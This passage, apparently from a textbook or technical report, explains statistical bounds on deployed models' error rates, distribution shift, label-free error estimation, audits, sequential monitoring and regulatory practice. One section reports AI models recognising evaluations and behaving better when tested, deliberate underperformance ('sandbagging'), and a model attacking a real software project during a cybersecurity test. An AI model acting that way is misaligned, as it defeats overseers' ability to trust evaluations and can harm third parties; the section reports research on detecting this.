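2. At each threshold, count the misses among the 300 images and compute the probability of that many or fewer if the true miss rate were 10%.
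3. If the probability is at most δ, accept the threshold and move to the next. Otherwise stop.
4. Use the last accepted threshold.

At δ = 0.05, the company can accept thresholds with up to 21 misses. The method needs no correction for the number of thresholds because it can accept a threshold whose true miss rate is above 10% only by first accepting the earliest such threshold in the list, which happens with probability at most δ. If the order were not fixed in advance, the company could apply the union bound instead. With 100 thresholds, that would allow only 13 misses, and people would have to look at more images.

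*Conformal risk control*, which several of the same researchers published in 2024, allows 29 misses because it gives a weaker guarantee. If the threshold is the 30th lowest of the 300 scores, a new image that deserves a flag is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the combined order, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is 30/301, just under 10%. That figure is an average over all the held-out samples the company could have drawn, and for about 47% of them the true miss rate of the chosen threshold is above 10%. A company that sets thresholds for thousands of products might accept this, since the miss rates would average out. For a single classifier, the ordered test gives 95% confidence that the miss rate of the chosen threshold is at most 10%.

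## When deployment inputs differ from the test sample

The company can be 95% confident that its threshold misses at most 10% of the images that deserve a flag, but only for images from the same distribution as the 300 held-out ones. Every training-set bound and test-set bound has the same restriction. If people start uploading different kinds of images, the bound still holds for the original distribution, but it doesn't limit the error rate that users now experience.

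### Kinds of shift

Write P(x) for how often each input arrives and P(y|x) for how often each label goes with it. A change in either is a *distribution shift*, and the common kinds differ in what stays the same:

- *Covariate shift* changes P(x) but not P(y|x). More photographs taken at night arrive, but the right answer for each photograph is the same as before.
- *Label shift* changes how common each label is, but not what the images with a given label look like. The share of images that deserve a flag rises from 3% to 10%.
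- *Concept shift* changes P(y|x). The company widens its rules, and images that it used to clear now deserve a flag.
- *Performative shift* comes from the model's own use, and can involve any of the others. Uploaders learn what the classifier clears and alter their images to match.

Real shifts often combine more than one kind of change. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give the example of medical diagnosis, where a flu season changes how common a disease is while mutations and partly effective drugs change its symptoms.

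A shift can also be harmless or even lower the error. Suppose 100 of the classifier's 200 test errors were misses among the 300 images that deserved a flag, and the other 100 were false flags among the remaining 9,700. Under label shift, the miss rate stays at 33.3% and the false-flag rate at 1.03%, and only the share of images that deserve a flag changes. If that share is 10%, the error rises from 2% to 4.3%. If it is 1%, the error falls to 1.4%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore argue that a company should raise an alarm when the error rises rather than whenever the inputs change.

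### A rare group that grows

Suppose instead that the classifier errs on 1% of ordinary images and on 30% of night photographs, which make up 2% of the test distribution. Its true error is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%.

If night photographs grow to 20% of uploads, the error becomes

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 30% = 6.8%.

The error has more than quadrupled, although the classifier has not changed and is no worse on either kind of image.

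On 10,000 test images the classifier would typically make 158 errors, which gives an exact 95% upper limit of 1.80% on its error rate. Each extra percentage point of night photographs adds 0.29 points of error, so the error rate exceeds that limit once night photographs make up more than about 2.8% of uploads. A larger test set would bring the limit closer to 1.58%, so an even smaller shift would push the error rate above it.

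The company can do this calculation only if it has thought of treating night photographs separately. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers statistical tests that search for subgroups in which a model's performance has fallen and check whether changes in particular variables explain the fall. The method is mainly for tabular data. On images or text, the tests can still detect a fall in accuracy, but they can explain it only if someone has first defined the concepts that might matter.

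### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error on a new distribution, the *target*, in terms of the error on the old one, the *source*. Their result covers two-class problems and a class H of models with VC dimension d. The user has m′ unlabelled inputs from each distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

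err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½Δ̂ + 4√( (2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ.

- err_S(h) is the source error, which the company can bound with its test set.
- Δ̂ is the *divergence* between the two samples. Any two models in H disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. Δ̂ is twice the largest difference between these shares over all pairs of models. It needs no labels, because two models can disagree whatever the right answer is.
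- The square root allows for estimating the divergence from a finite sample.
- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single model in H achieves.

For the proof, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On target inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus half the true divergence. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*). Adding these gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

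In the night photograph example, only the share of night photographs changes, from 2% to 20%, so no pair of models' disagreement rate can change by more than 18 points. If H contains two models that disagree on exactly the night photographs, half the divergence is 18 points. The bound is then 19.6% plus λ, while the true error is 6.8%. The bound has to cover a model that gets every night photograph wrong. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the bound is loose because the divergence takes the worst case over both models in the pair, and neither has to be the one in use.

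The sampling term is also large. For the company's linear classifier with d = 101, the term is 22 points with a million unlabelled images of each kind, and reducing it to one point would take about 680 million. The divergence is also hard to compute, because it requires finding the model that best separates source inputs from target inputs, which is intractable for most model classes. In practice people train an ordinary classifier instead. If that classifier is not the best possible one, it understates the divergence, and the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

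More unlabelled data and more computing power would reduce both problems, but neither helps with λ, which includes the target error of h*. Suppose the company widens its rules so that 5% of images, all of which the classifier used to clear correctly, now deserve a flag. The classifier's error rises from 2% to 7%. The images are the same, so the divergence is zero and the first three terms do not change. Only λ increases, to at least 5%, and the company cannot find that out without labelling some images under the new rules.

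People often respond to a large divergence by training a model to represent source and target inputs similarly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that this cannot make the target error small if no single classifier does well on both distributions. The features that separate the two distributions may also be the ones that determine the label.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

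*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies learners that receive labelled source examples but only unlabelled target examples. Such a learner can succeed if the divergence and λ are both small. The paper proves that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. If one is missing, every learning method has some target on which its error is at least 50% with probability at least 1/2, however much data it gets.

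One construction uses evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the source, all labelled 0, and the even-numbered points are the target, all labelled 1. No point belongs to both, so the covariate shift assumption holds. Because the points alternate, any interval contains almost the same share of each, and the divergence for simple threshold rules is close to zero. Yet a rule that fits the source perfectly gets almost every target point wrong. If the target labels were all 0, the same rule would get almost every target point right, and the learner, which sees no target labels, would have received the same data.

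The same argument applies to estimating error. Under these two labellings, the target errors of any fixed model add up to 100%. If the model errs on 2% of target inputs under one labelling, it errs on 98% under the other. Any estimate from the available data is therefore off by at least 48 percentage points in one of the two cases.

Ben-David and colleagues also studied a common remedy, which gives more weight to the source examples that resemble the target. In their example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the model must predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The true source label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else, so the best cut-off is 0.7, with a source error of 10%. The target contains only numbers above 0.9. If their label is 1, as in the source, the 0.7 cut-off gets all of them wrong and the rule learned from the reweighted examples gets all of them right.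 If their label is 0, the results are reversed.

Two uploads are almost never identical, and when inputs do not repeat, any labels in the two samples are consistent with covariate shift. This holds even though real images seldom alternate like the points on the line. The company therefore cannot use such data to test whether covariate shift holds, and can only judge whether it is plausible.

### How much performance changes

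*WILDS* (2020) is the usual starting point for measuring shifts between real sources of data. Its test examples come from places or periods absent from the training data, such as wildlife photographs from new cameras, tissue slides from new hospitals, or satellite images from 2016 onwards for models trained on images from before 2013. Several of its datasets are scored on the worst-served group instead of the average. For product reviews, the score is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers.

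Newer models still have this problem. *OODBench* (2026) tested ten leading vision-language models on street scenes, and all of them did significantly worse on the hard images from outside the usual distribution.

The largest recent study of this problem in language models is Seegmiller and Preum (2026), *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They used a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024, and built 192 settings in which the fine-tuning prompts came from an earlier time, a different group of users or a different region than the evaluation prompts. They trained 81 models and compared each with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the evaluation setting. GPT-4o judged which model's answer was better.

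| What differed | Similarity of prompts | Comparisons lost to the oracle | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The MAUVE similarity score averages 0.96 for two random samples from the whole collection. The average loss rate over the three rows is 73%, which the paper calls a performance drop. A model can give a good answer and still lose a comparison, so this is not an error rate. For shifts over time, the oracle's advantage is modest but tends to grow with the delay.

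The table also shows that the size of a shift can predict the harm poorly. Prompts from different user groups are more alike than prompts from different months, yet the loss rate across user groups is twice as high. This may be partly because heavy users send many variations of one template. An oracle trained on the same users' prompts could then have seen near copies of the evaluation prompts, even though Seegmiller and Preum removed exact overlaps.

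### Estimating error without labels

Unlabelled images from deployment are easy to collect, so many methods estimate a model's error from them. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing labels.

**Thresholded confidence** estimates the live error from the model's own scores. The company finds the score that 2% of its test images fall below, to match the 2% test error rate. If 5% of live images fall below that score, the estimated live error is 5%. This assumes that scores and mistakes are related in the same way on live images. If the classifier is as confident about its mistakes on night photographs as it is about its correct answers, the estimate stays the same while the true error quadruples. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) points out that such methods can fail under large changes of style for this reason, and that methods based on the distance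 between distributions cannot distinguish a harmless new background from a change in the features that matter.

**Disagreement between models** estimates error using two copies of the classifier trained with different random seeds. On average, the rate at which the copies disagree on live images equals their error rate if the combined predictions of many such copies are calibrated on those images. Copies trained on the same images may make the same mistakes. When they do, they agree and the estimate is too low.

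**Accuracy on the line** is a pattern seen across many models, including those tested on the rebuilt ImageNet, in which accuracy on the new distribution is roughly a straight-line function of accuracy on the old one. Fitting the line requires labels from the new distribution. But the rate at which pairs of models agree often follows the same line and can be measured without labels, so it can be used to estimate accuracy on the new distribution. This method needs a pool of models, 48 in one comparison, and assumes that the two lines coincide.

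*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It scored each method on how well it ranked the models by true accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is chance and −1 is the reverse order.

| Dataset | What changes | Thresholded confidence | Agreement between models | Methods above 0.7, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial noise and blur | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
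| ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam | New wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods do well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies mostly used to test them, but badly on many natural shifts, and worst when the target is a single subgroup. In CelebA, a set of portraits, most of the blond people in the training data are women, and the models confidently classify blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues did not find this failure in subgroups that had no such misleading association with the label.

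As with complexity measures, even a perfect ranking would not give the company an error rate. Checking whether a method's assumption holds also does not reliably predict how well the method will work. Disagreement methods rely on calibration, which did not hold on two of the datasets, yet agreement between models ranked the models well on both (0.93 and 0.98).

### Labels from live traffic

If covariate shift holds, the company can reuse its old test labels through *importance weighting*. Each test example gets the weight

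w(x) = P_live(x) / P_test(x),

and the weighted average of the errors on the test set estimates the live error. Night photographs went from 2% to 20%, so each gets a weight of 10, and each ordinary image gets 0.80/0.98, or 0.816. The test set has 98 errors on ordinary images and 60 on night photographs, so the estimate is (98 × 0.816 + 60 × 10)/10,000 = 6.8%, which is correct.

Nearly all of this estimate comes from 200 night photographs, so it is less precise than you would expect from the number of test images. Its standard error is 0.65 percentage points, about the same as from 1,500 freshly labelled live images. Computing an exact limit for each group, with δ split between them, gives a 95% upper limit of 8.4%.

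Importance weighting fails when the test set contains few or none of the new inputs. If only 10 of the 10,000 test images were night photographs, each would have a weight of 200, and a single error among them would add two points to the estimate. If the test set had no night photographs, the weight would be infinite. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that statistical guarantees for weighted methods typically become vacuous when the weights have no upper limit. The company can easily calculate the weights only if it knows which groups have grown. Otherwise a model has to estimate them, and that model's errors carry over into the result.

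A *random audit* doesn't require assuming covariate shift or estimating weights. The company labels a random sample of its live images, and the test-set bound applies with live traffic as D. If an audit of 500 images finds 34 errors, the exact 95% upper limit is 9.0%. The lower limit from the same data is 5.0%, high enough to reject the old limit of 1.80%.

The company can get a tighter error bound from the same number of labels by auditing flagged and cleared images separately, because people already review every flagged image. Suppose that in one month the classifier flags 3,000 of 100,000 uploads, and reviewers find that 1,000 of the flags were false. The company then labels a random 1,000 of the 97,000 cleared images and finds 10 that deserved a flag. With 95% confidence, at most 1.69% of the cleared images, or about 1,640, deserved a flag. Adding the 1,000 false flags gives an upper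 limit of 2.6% on the classifier's error rate for the month. A random sample of 1,000 from all uploads, with 20 errors, would have given an upper limit of 2.9%.

Estimating a deployed model's error requires a random sample of the images it receives in deployment. Images that users complain about are useful for finding faults, but they represent an unknown share of all the faults. The estimate also applies only to the period the sample came from.

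A few labelled examples from deployment can help set a model's alarm threshold, even when they are too few to bound its error tightly. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector of alignment failures in AI systems on many benchmarks, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures found. The median F1 was 0.706 with a fixed alarm threshold and 0.793 when the threshold was fitted to ten random labelled items from each benchmark. A standard label-free correction for changed class frequencies scored at most 0.690, which is lower than the fixed threshold. However, if a model gets all ten labelled items right, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true error is still 26%.

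### Tracking error after release

If a company tests every month, at the 5% level, whether its model's error has risen, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year can reach 46% even when nothing has changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the more extreme case of recalculating an ordinary confidence limit after each new result, and the false-alarm rate soon exceeded the stated 10%.

Their alternative is a *sequential test*, which the company can check as often as it likes:

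1. Before release, use the test set to compute an upper limit U on the test error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
2. As labelled live examples arrive, keep updating a lower limit L on the average live error so far. The formula must hold at all times at once with probability at least 1 − δ₂.
3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

A false alarm requires U to be too low or L to be too high at some point, so the chance that one ever happens is at most δ₁ + δ₂.

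One way to get a lower limit L that holds at all times is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the classifier will make errors, at odds that would be fair if the live error were p. If the live error is p or less, the gambler does not gain on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars at any point, the company can therefore reject p with 95% confidence. L is the smallest p not yet rejected.

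With U at 1.80% and a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm level is 2.80%. If the live error has been 6.8% since release, a gambler who places the best possible bets needs about 140 labelled images to reach 20 dollars. The company would need somewhat more because it does not know the best bets in advance.

Harmless shifts do not set off the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones. Moving the digits sideways, which barely affects whether a person can read them, consistently set off the alarm, while blurring them or drawing a zigzag across them did not. The method needs true labels, though they may arrive late. The live examples must be independent but need not come from one fixed distribution. When the distribution drifts, L needs a different formula, since the simple gambling argument assumes a constant error rate.

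An average taken since release hides a recent bad period behind a long good one. If the classifier has an error of 1.58% for 100 days and 6.8% afterwards, the average takes another 24 days to rise by one percentage point, even if the company labels everything. The company could instead start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of them does. It would lose the guarantee that a false alarm probably never happens, but the average time to a false alarm would still be at least 1/δ days. A company that wants this average to be at least 1,000 days has to set δ to 0.001.

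Model-generated labels can supplement a small number of human labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label many live inputs and a few human labels to measure and subtract the bias in the model's labels. The estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, although a bad one makes it less precise. Each step of their experiments had one human label and 15 unlabelled inputs. When a language model began to receive harder questions, its average error crossed the allowed limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with this method and at about step 530 with human labels alone. The experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a lower chance would delay the alarm further.

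*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to detect harmful shifts without labels from deployment. Zhang and colleagues object that methods of this type need assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are hard to check. In their image experiment, another label-free monitor never raised an alarm, even though the model's error had passed the limit.

### Models that recognise a test

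Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from benchmarks and some from real users, and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

When a model can tell test transcripts from real ones with an AUC of 0.83, the assumption that test and live inputs come from the same distribution fails. If test prompts were a random sample of real ones, no model, however capable, could tell them apart better than chance. An AUC of 0.83 is possible only if some set of transcripts is over 41 percentage points more common in the tests than in real use, or the reverse, a large shift even if the questions cover the same topics.

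If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the gap between its test error and its deployment error can be larger than under an ordinary shift. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 5% of real conversations but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises every test. A test of 3,000 prompts finds no violations, and the exact 95% upper limit is 0.1%. More test prompts would move the limit further below the true rate of 5%. Importance weighting cannot correct the estimate, because the test contains no prompts that look real to the model.

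There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned being tested in its written reasoning, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

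The UK AI Security Institute faced the same problem in 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of its cybersecurity tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, describes replaying the scenario. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. We cannot tell from the replay's attack rates alone whether these models are safer or only behave better when they suspect a test. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. This is evidence against the idea that it attacked only because it thought the target was fake, unless it did not believe what it was told.

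A model could also deliberately underperform in a test, which would make its measured error too high and hide what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration restored these models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform.

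Random audits avoid the problem if the company chooses which answers to label after the model has given them, because the model then can't tell which prompts will be audited. But the audit finds failures only after they have happened. A company can accept that more easily when the failure is a wrongly cleared image than when it is an AI agent attacking someone's software.

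## How error rates are stated in practice

Few published documents state an error rate as fully as "with 95% confidence, at most 2.25% of images like these". Among regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has come closest to asking for such a statement. Its first idea was to derive the number from training-set bounds.

### Generalisation bounds in aviation guidance

EASA certifies aircraft and their equipment in Europe. From July 2019 to March 2020 it worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software with neural networks, to study whether such networks could be used in safety-critical systems. A second joint project followed. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) summarise both in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. They also correct the first report, whose wording could suggest that developers may use the test set while they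 are still tuning. They write that developers should evaluate only one trained model on the test set, and that a developer who tests several must control this carefully or lose the guarantee on the model's error. They add that a system in flight must check that its inputs match the distribution used in development, because the guarantee depends on this.

The work fed into EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Its objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." The explanation under it defines ε and δ in the usual way and gives an example based on the VC dimension d, in which the gap between training error and true error is below

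√( (d ln(2m/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

This is Vapnik's classical bound without two of its constants. For the company's linear classifier, with 100 features and 100,000 training images, it gives 8.8 points instead of 9.3. For the ten-layer network with a million weights, whose VC dimension may be as high as 119 million, the logarithm is negative with a million training examples, so the formula has no meaning.

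EASA accepts that bounds for large models are often too large to use without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it allows for sharper bounds in future. In the meantime, applicants can use the testing phase to get a bound that does not depend on the model's complexity, which is the test-set bound. EASA notes the drawback that applicants then need a large test set as well as a training set.

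Several other objectives protect that number. The test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. If a poor test result leads the developer to change the data or the settings, the test set may no longer be valid, and the developer may have to collect another. Applicants also have to document any pruning or rounding of the weights and assess its effect on the model. Objective LM-14 is to verify the promised bound on the test set. This is a useful check of a training-set bound, but it checks nothing if the bound came from the same test set, so an applicant who takes the testing route needs a second test set.

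The definition of the gap compares training error with "expected operational error", but the two belong to the same distribution only if the training data represent the conditions in which the system will fly. EASA addresses this with separate objectives on the operating domain and on how well the data represent it, so the bound can be trusted only as far as the evidence that those objectives are met.

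None of this is binding law yet. EASA presents Issue 02 of the guidance, dated March 2024, as a first set of objectives, though it can apply the issue to a particular certification project. EASA is basing its rulemaking on Issue 02 and made its first proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It published a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

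### A medical device with its sample and interval

American medical device rules have produced more complete statements, because companies must submit a clinical study and the regulator publishes a summary. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance from January 2025, has appendices with an example model card (a short standard description of a model) and an example public summary. Like all FDA guidance, it is nonbinding. The final version is on FDA's "B-list" of documents it plans to publish as resources permit.

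A real case is older than the guidance. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. The study enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and 819 of them had both a usable result from the software and a reference diagnosis from an expert reading centre. The published results were:

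| Patients | Correct | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With more than mild disease | 173 of 198 | 87.4% | 81.9% to 91.7% |
| Without | 556 of 621 | 89.5% | 86.9% to 91.8% |

The exact binomial calculation reproduces both intervals. The software missed 12.6% of the patients it is meant to find, and the true rate could plausibly be between 8.3% and 18.1%. Only the 198 patients with the disease, out of 819 in total, help narrow that range. Cutting the margin from about five percentage points to two would take roughly 1,060 patients with the disease, or some 4,400 in total if the disease were as common as in this study.

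The figures count patients instead of photographs, which avoids the clustering problem in the study of premature babies' eyes. But they leave out 81 people the software could not assess. A clinic that wants to know how often the software will give a correct answer across all its patients has to allow for such cases.

### The accuracy duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not require a sample size, interval or confidence level. Declaring "accuracy: 98%" may be enough to satisfy its wording, although other parts of the Act require providers to keep dated and signed test reports and to describe performance for particular groups of people.

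As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in the summer, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the change covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15. For AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. One purpose of the delay is to have technical standards ready first, and those standards could supply the statistics that Article 15 leaves out. The company's image classifier will probably never be subject to this duty, since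 Annex III does not list the screening of uploads.

Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme in which TÜV Austria, a private testing and certification company, tests a performance requirement statistically on independent samples from the domain where the system will be used. Suppose the requirement were a true error of at most 2.5%, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 test images, a classifier would pass if it made at most 224 errors. A classifier with a true error of 2.25% meets the requirement but would pass only about half the time, while one at 2% would pass 96% of the time. The developer therefore needs either a model that is clearly better than the requirement or a larger test set.

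### Intervals in language model reports

Developers of language models publish a system card, a long report on capabilities and safety tests, with each major release. Some cards give intervals, but the intervals do not all measure the same kind of uncertainty.

OpenAI's December 2024 card for its o1 model is unusually clear about what its error intervals cover. For some tests, the company ran the model on each problem many times and calculated 95% intervals by the bootstrap, which recalculates the score on thousands of random resamples of the results. OpenAI kept the set of problems fixed and resampled only the attempts. According to the card, this can understate the uncertainty for very small sets of problems because it ignores variation between problems.

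The margin of error can depend heavily on whether attempts or tasks are resampled. GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop tasks five times each and had an error rate of 12.8%. Resampling attempts gives a 95% margin of about 1 percentage point, because 48 of the tasks had the same result on all five attempts. Resampling tasks gives a margin of about 9 points. In NIST's terms, the narrow interval is for benchmark accuracy on those 50 tasks, and the wide one is for generalized accuracy on similar desktop tasks.

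METR, an independent evaluator, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. For each estimate, it resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within families, then attempts, which makes the intervals wide. In August 2025, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, with an interval from about 1 hour to nearly 4½ hours.

Anthropic's 2025 system cards print a ± figure beside the share of harmful requests that a model handled safely. Readers need to know whether this figure is one standard error or a 95% margin of error, which is about twice as wide. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, reports a standard error alongside accuracy by default. It can account for clusters of related questions, but only if the tester specifies which questions belong together.

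### What counts as one error

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, an error rate of about 3%. When an answer counted only if the model was right across repeated tries and close variants of the question, the same five averaged 86%, an error rate of 14%.

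Both figures are error rates of the same systems, and each is the right one for some users. The first is the chance that one answer to one question is wrong, and the second is the share of questions on which the model is unreliable. A model that failed at random on 3% of tries, whatever the question, would get five tries in a row right 86% of the time. A model that failed on the same 3% of questions every time would score 97% whether it had to be right once or five times in a row. The two models would have the same single-try score, although a user who asked the same kind of question every day would quickly notice the difference.

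The image classifier has the same problem. In the example where its 200 errors all fell in 40 of 1,000 scenes, the error rate is 2% per image but 4% per scene (95% upper limit 5.2%). The per-image rate is relevant to a moderator who looks at single images, and the per-scene rate to a user whose whole burst is held up by one false flag.

### Failures too rare to count

For some failures, an upper limit of a few per cent, or even one in a million, is far too high. Aviation engineers usually take "extremely improbable", the standard for failures that could destroy an aircraft, to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. By the zero-error rule, showing at 95% confidence that a system meets this standard takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel.

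Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no statistical shortcut avoids the long testing needed to confirm a very low failure rate. Engineers can't rely on extrapolating the falling failure rate as they test and repair a program, because every repair produces a new program and the extrapolation has to run far below any rate observed in the tests. Another option is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But confirming independence at that level takes as much testing as the combined system would. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicts.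 The same doubt about independence applies to a language model that monitors another one with similar training.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by the Bayesian route. Somebody who starts out knowing almost nothing about a program's failure rate, and then watches it run for t hours without a failure, should put the chance that it survives another s hours at

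t / (t + s).

After 10,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 99.9% chance of running for another ten hours without one, a 50% chance of running for another 10,000, and about a one in 100,000 chance of running for another billion. Prior knowledge could raise these figures, but it would have to be almost as strong as the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual sources of such knowledge, including careful development, experience with similar programs and formal proof, and found none that could support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Mathematical proof has improved greatly since, but it can exclude only failures that somebody has specified, and nobody can formally define an image that should be flagged.

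Driving is a milder case because the standard is human drivers, who fail more often. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-error rule, driverless cars would have to travel 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it.

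Ten years later, the first of these distances is within reach. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, 31 million of them in the last three months. Even if that pace doesn't increase, the total would reach about 280 million by the end of 2026. But the 275-million-mile requirement applies only if nobody dies. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved a Waymo car, and press reports attribute both crashes to other road users. The human rate includes every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison includes these as well. With two deaths, the required distance is about 580 million miles.

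Waymo has updated its software many times, so the miles belong to a series of models and the total describes none of them exactly. The national death rate also includes driving on rural roads and in weather that its cars have seldom encountered. The company therefore compares itself with human drivers in the same cities, and on types of crash that are more common than fatal ones. Up to September 2025 it reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. This comparison needs far fewer miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, 3.9 million miles with no injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. The comparison is evidence about deaths only to the extent that cars that avoid serious injuries also avoid deaths, which is likely but not covered by any statistical limit.

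### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

A language model may answer a billion requests a day. If 1,000 test requests produce no harmful answer, the upper limit on the rate is 0.3% at 95% confidence, which allows 3 million harmful answers a day. To get more information from the same 1,000 requests, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model misbehaves in a single answer to that request, instead of recording only whether it misbehaved. A request that caused no misbehaviour in the test may have a probability of one in a million or one in ten, and the second is much more worrying.

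The method works in three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test request, either from the probabilities that the model gives to particular words or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). For many kinds of distribution, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line once the score is high enough.
3. Fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

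If p is the elicitation probability of the worst request, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the worst request in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000, the values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives probabilities of 0.2% for the worst request in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million.

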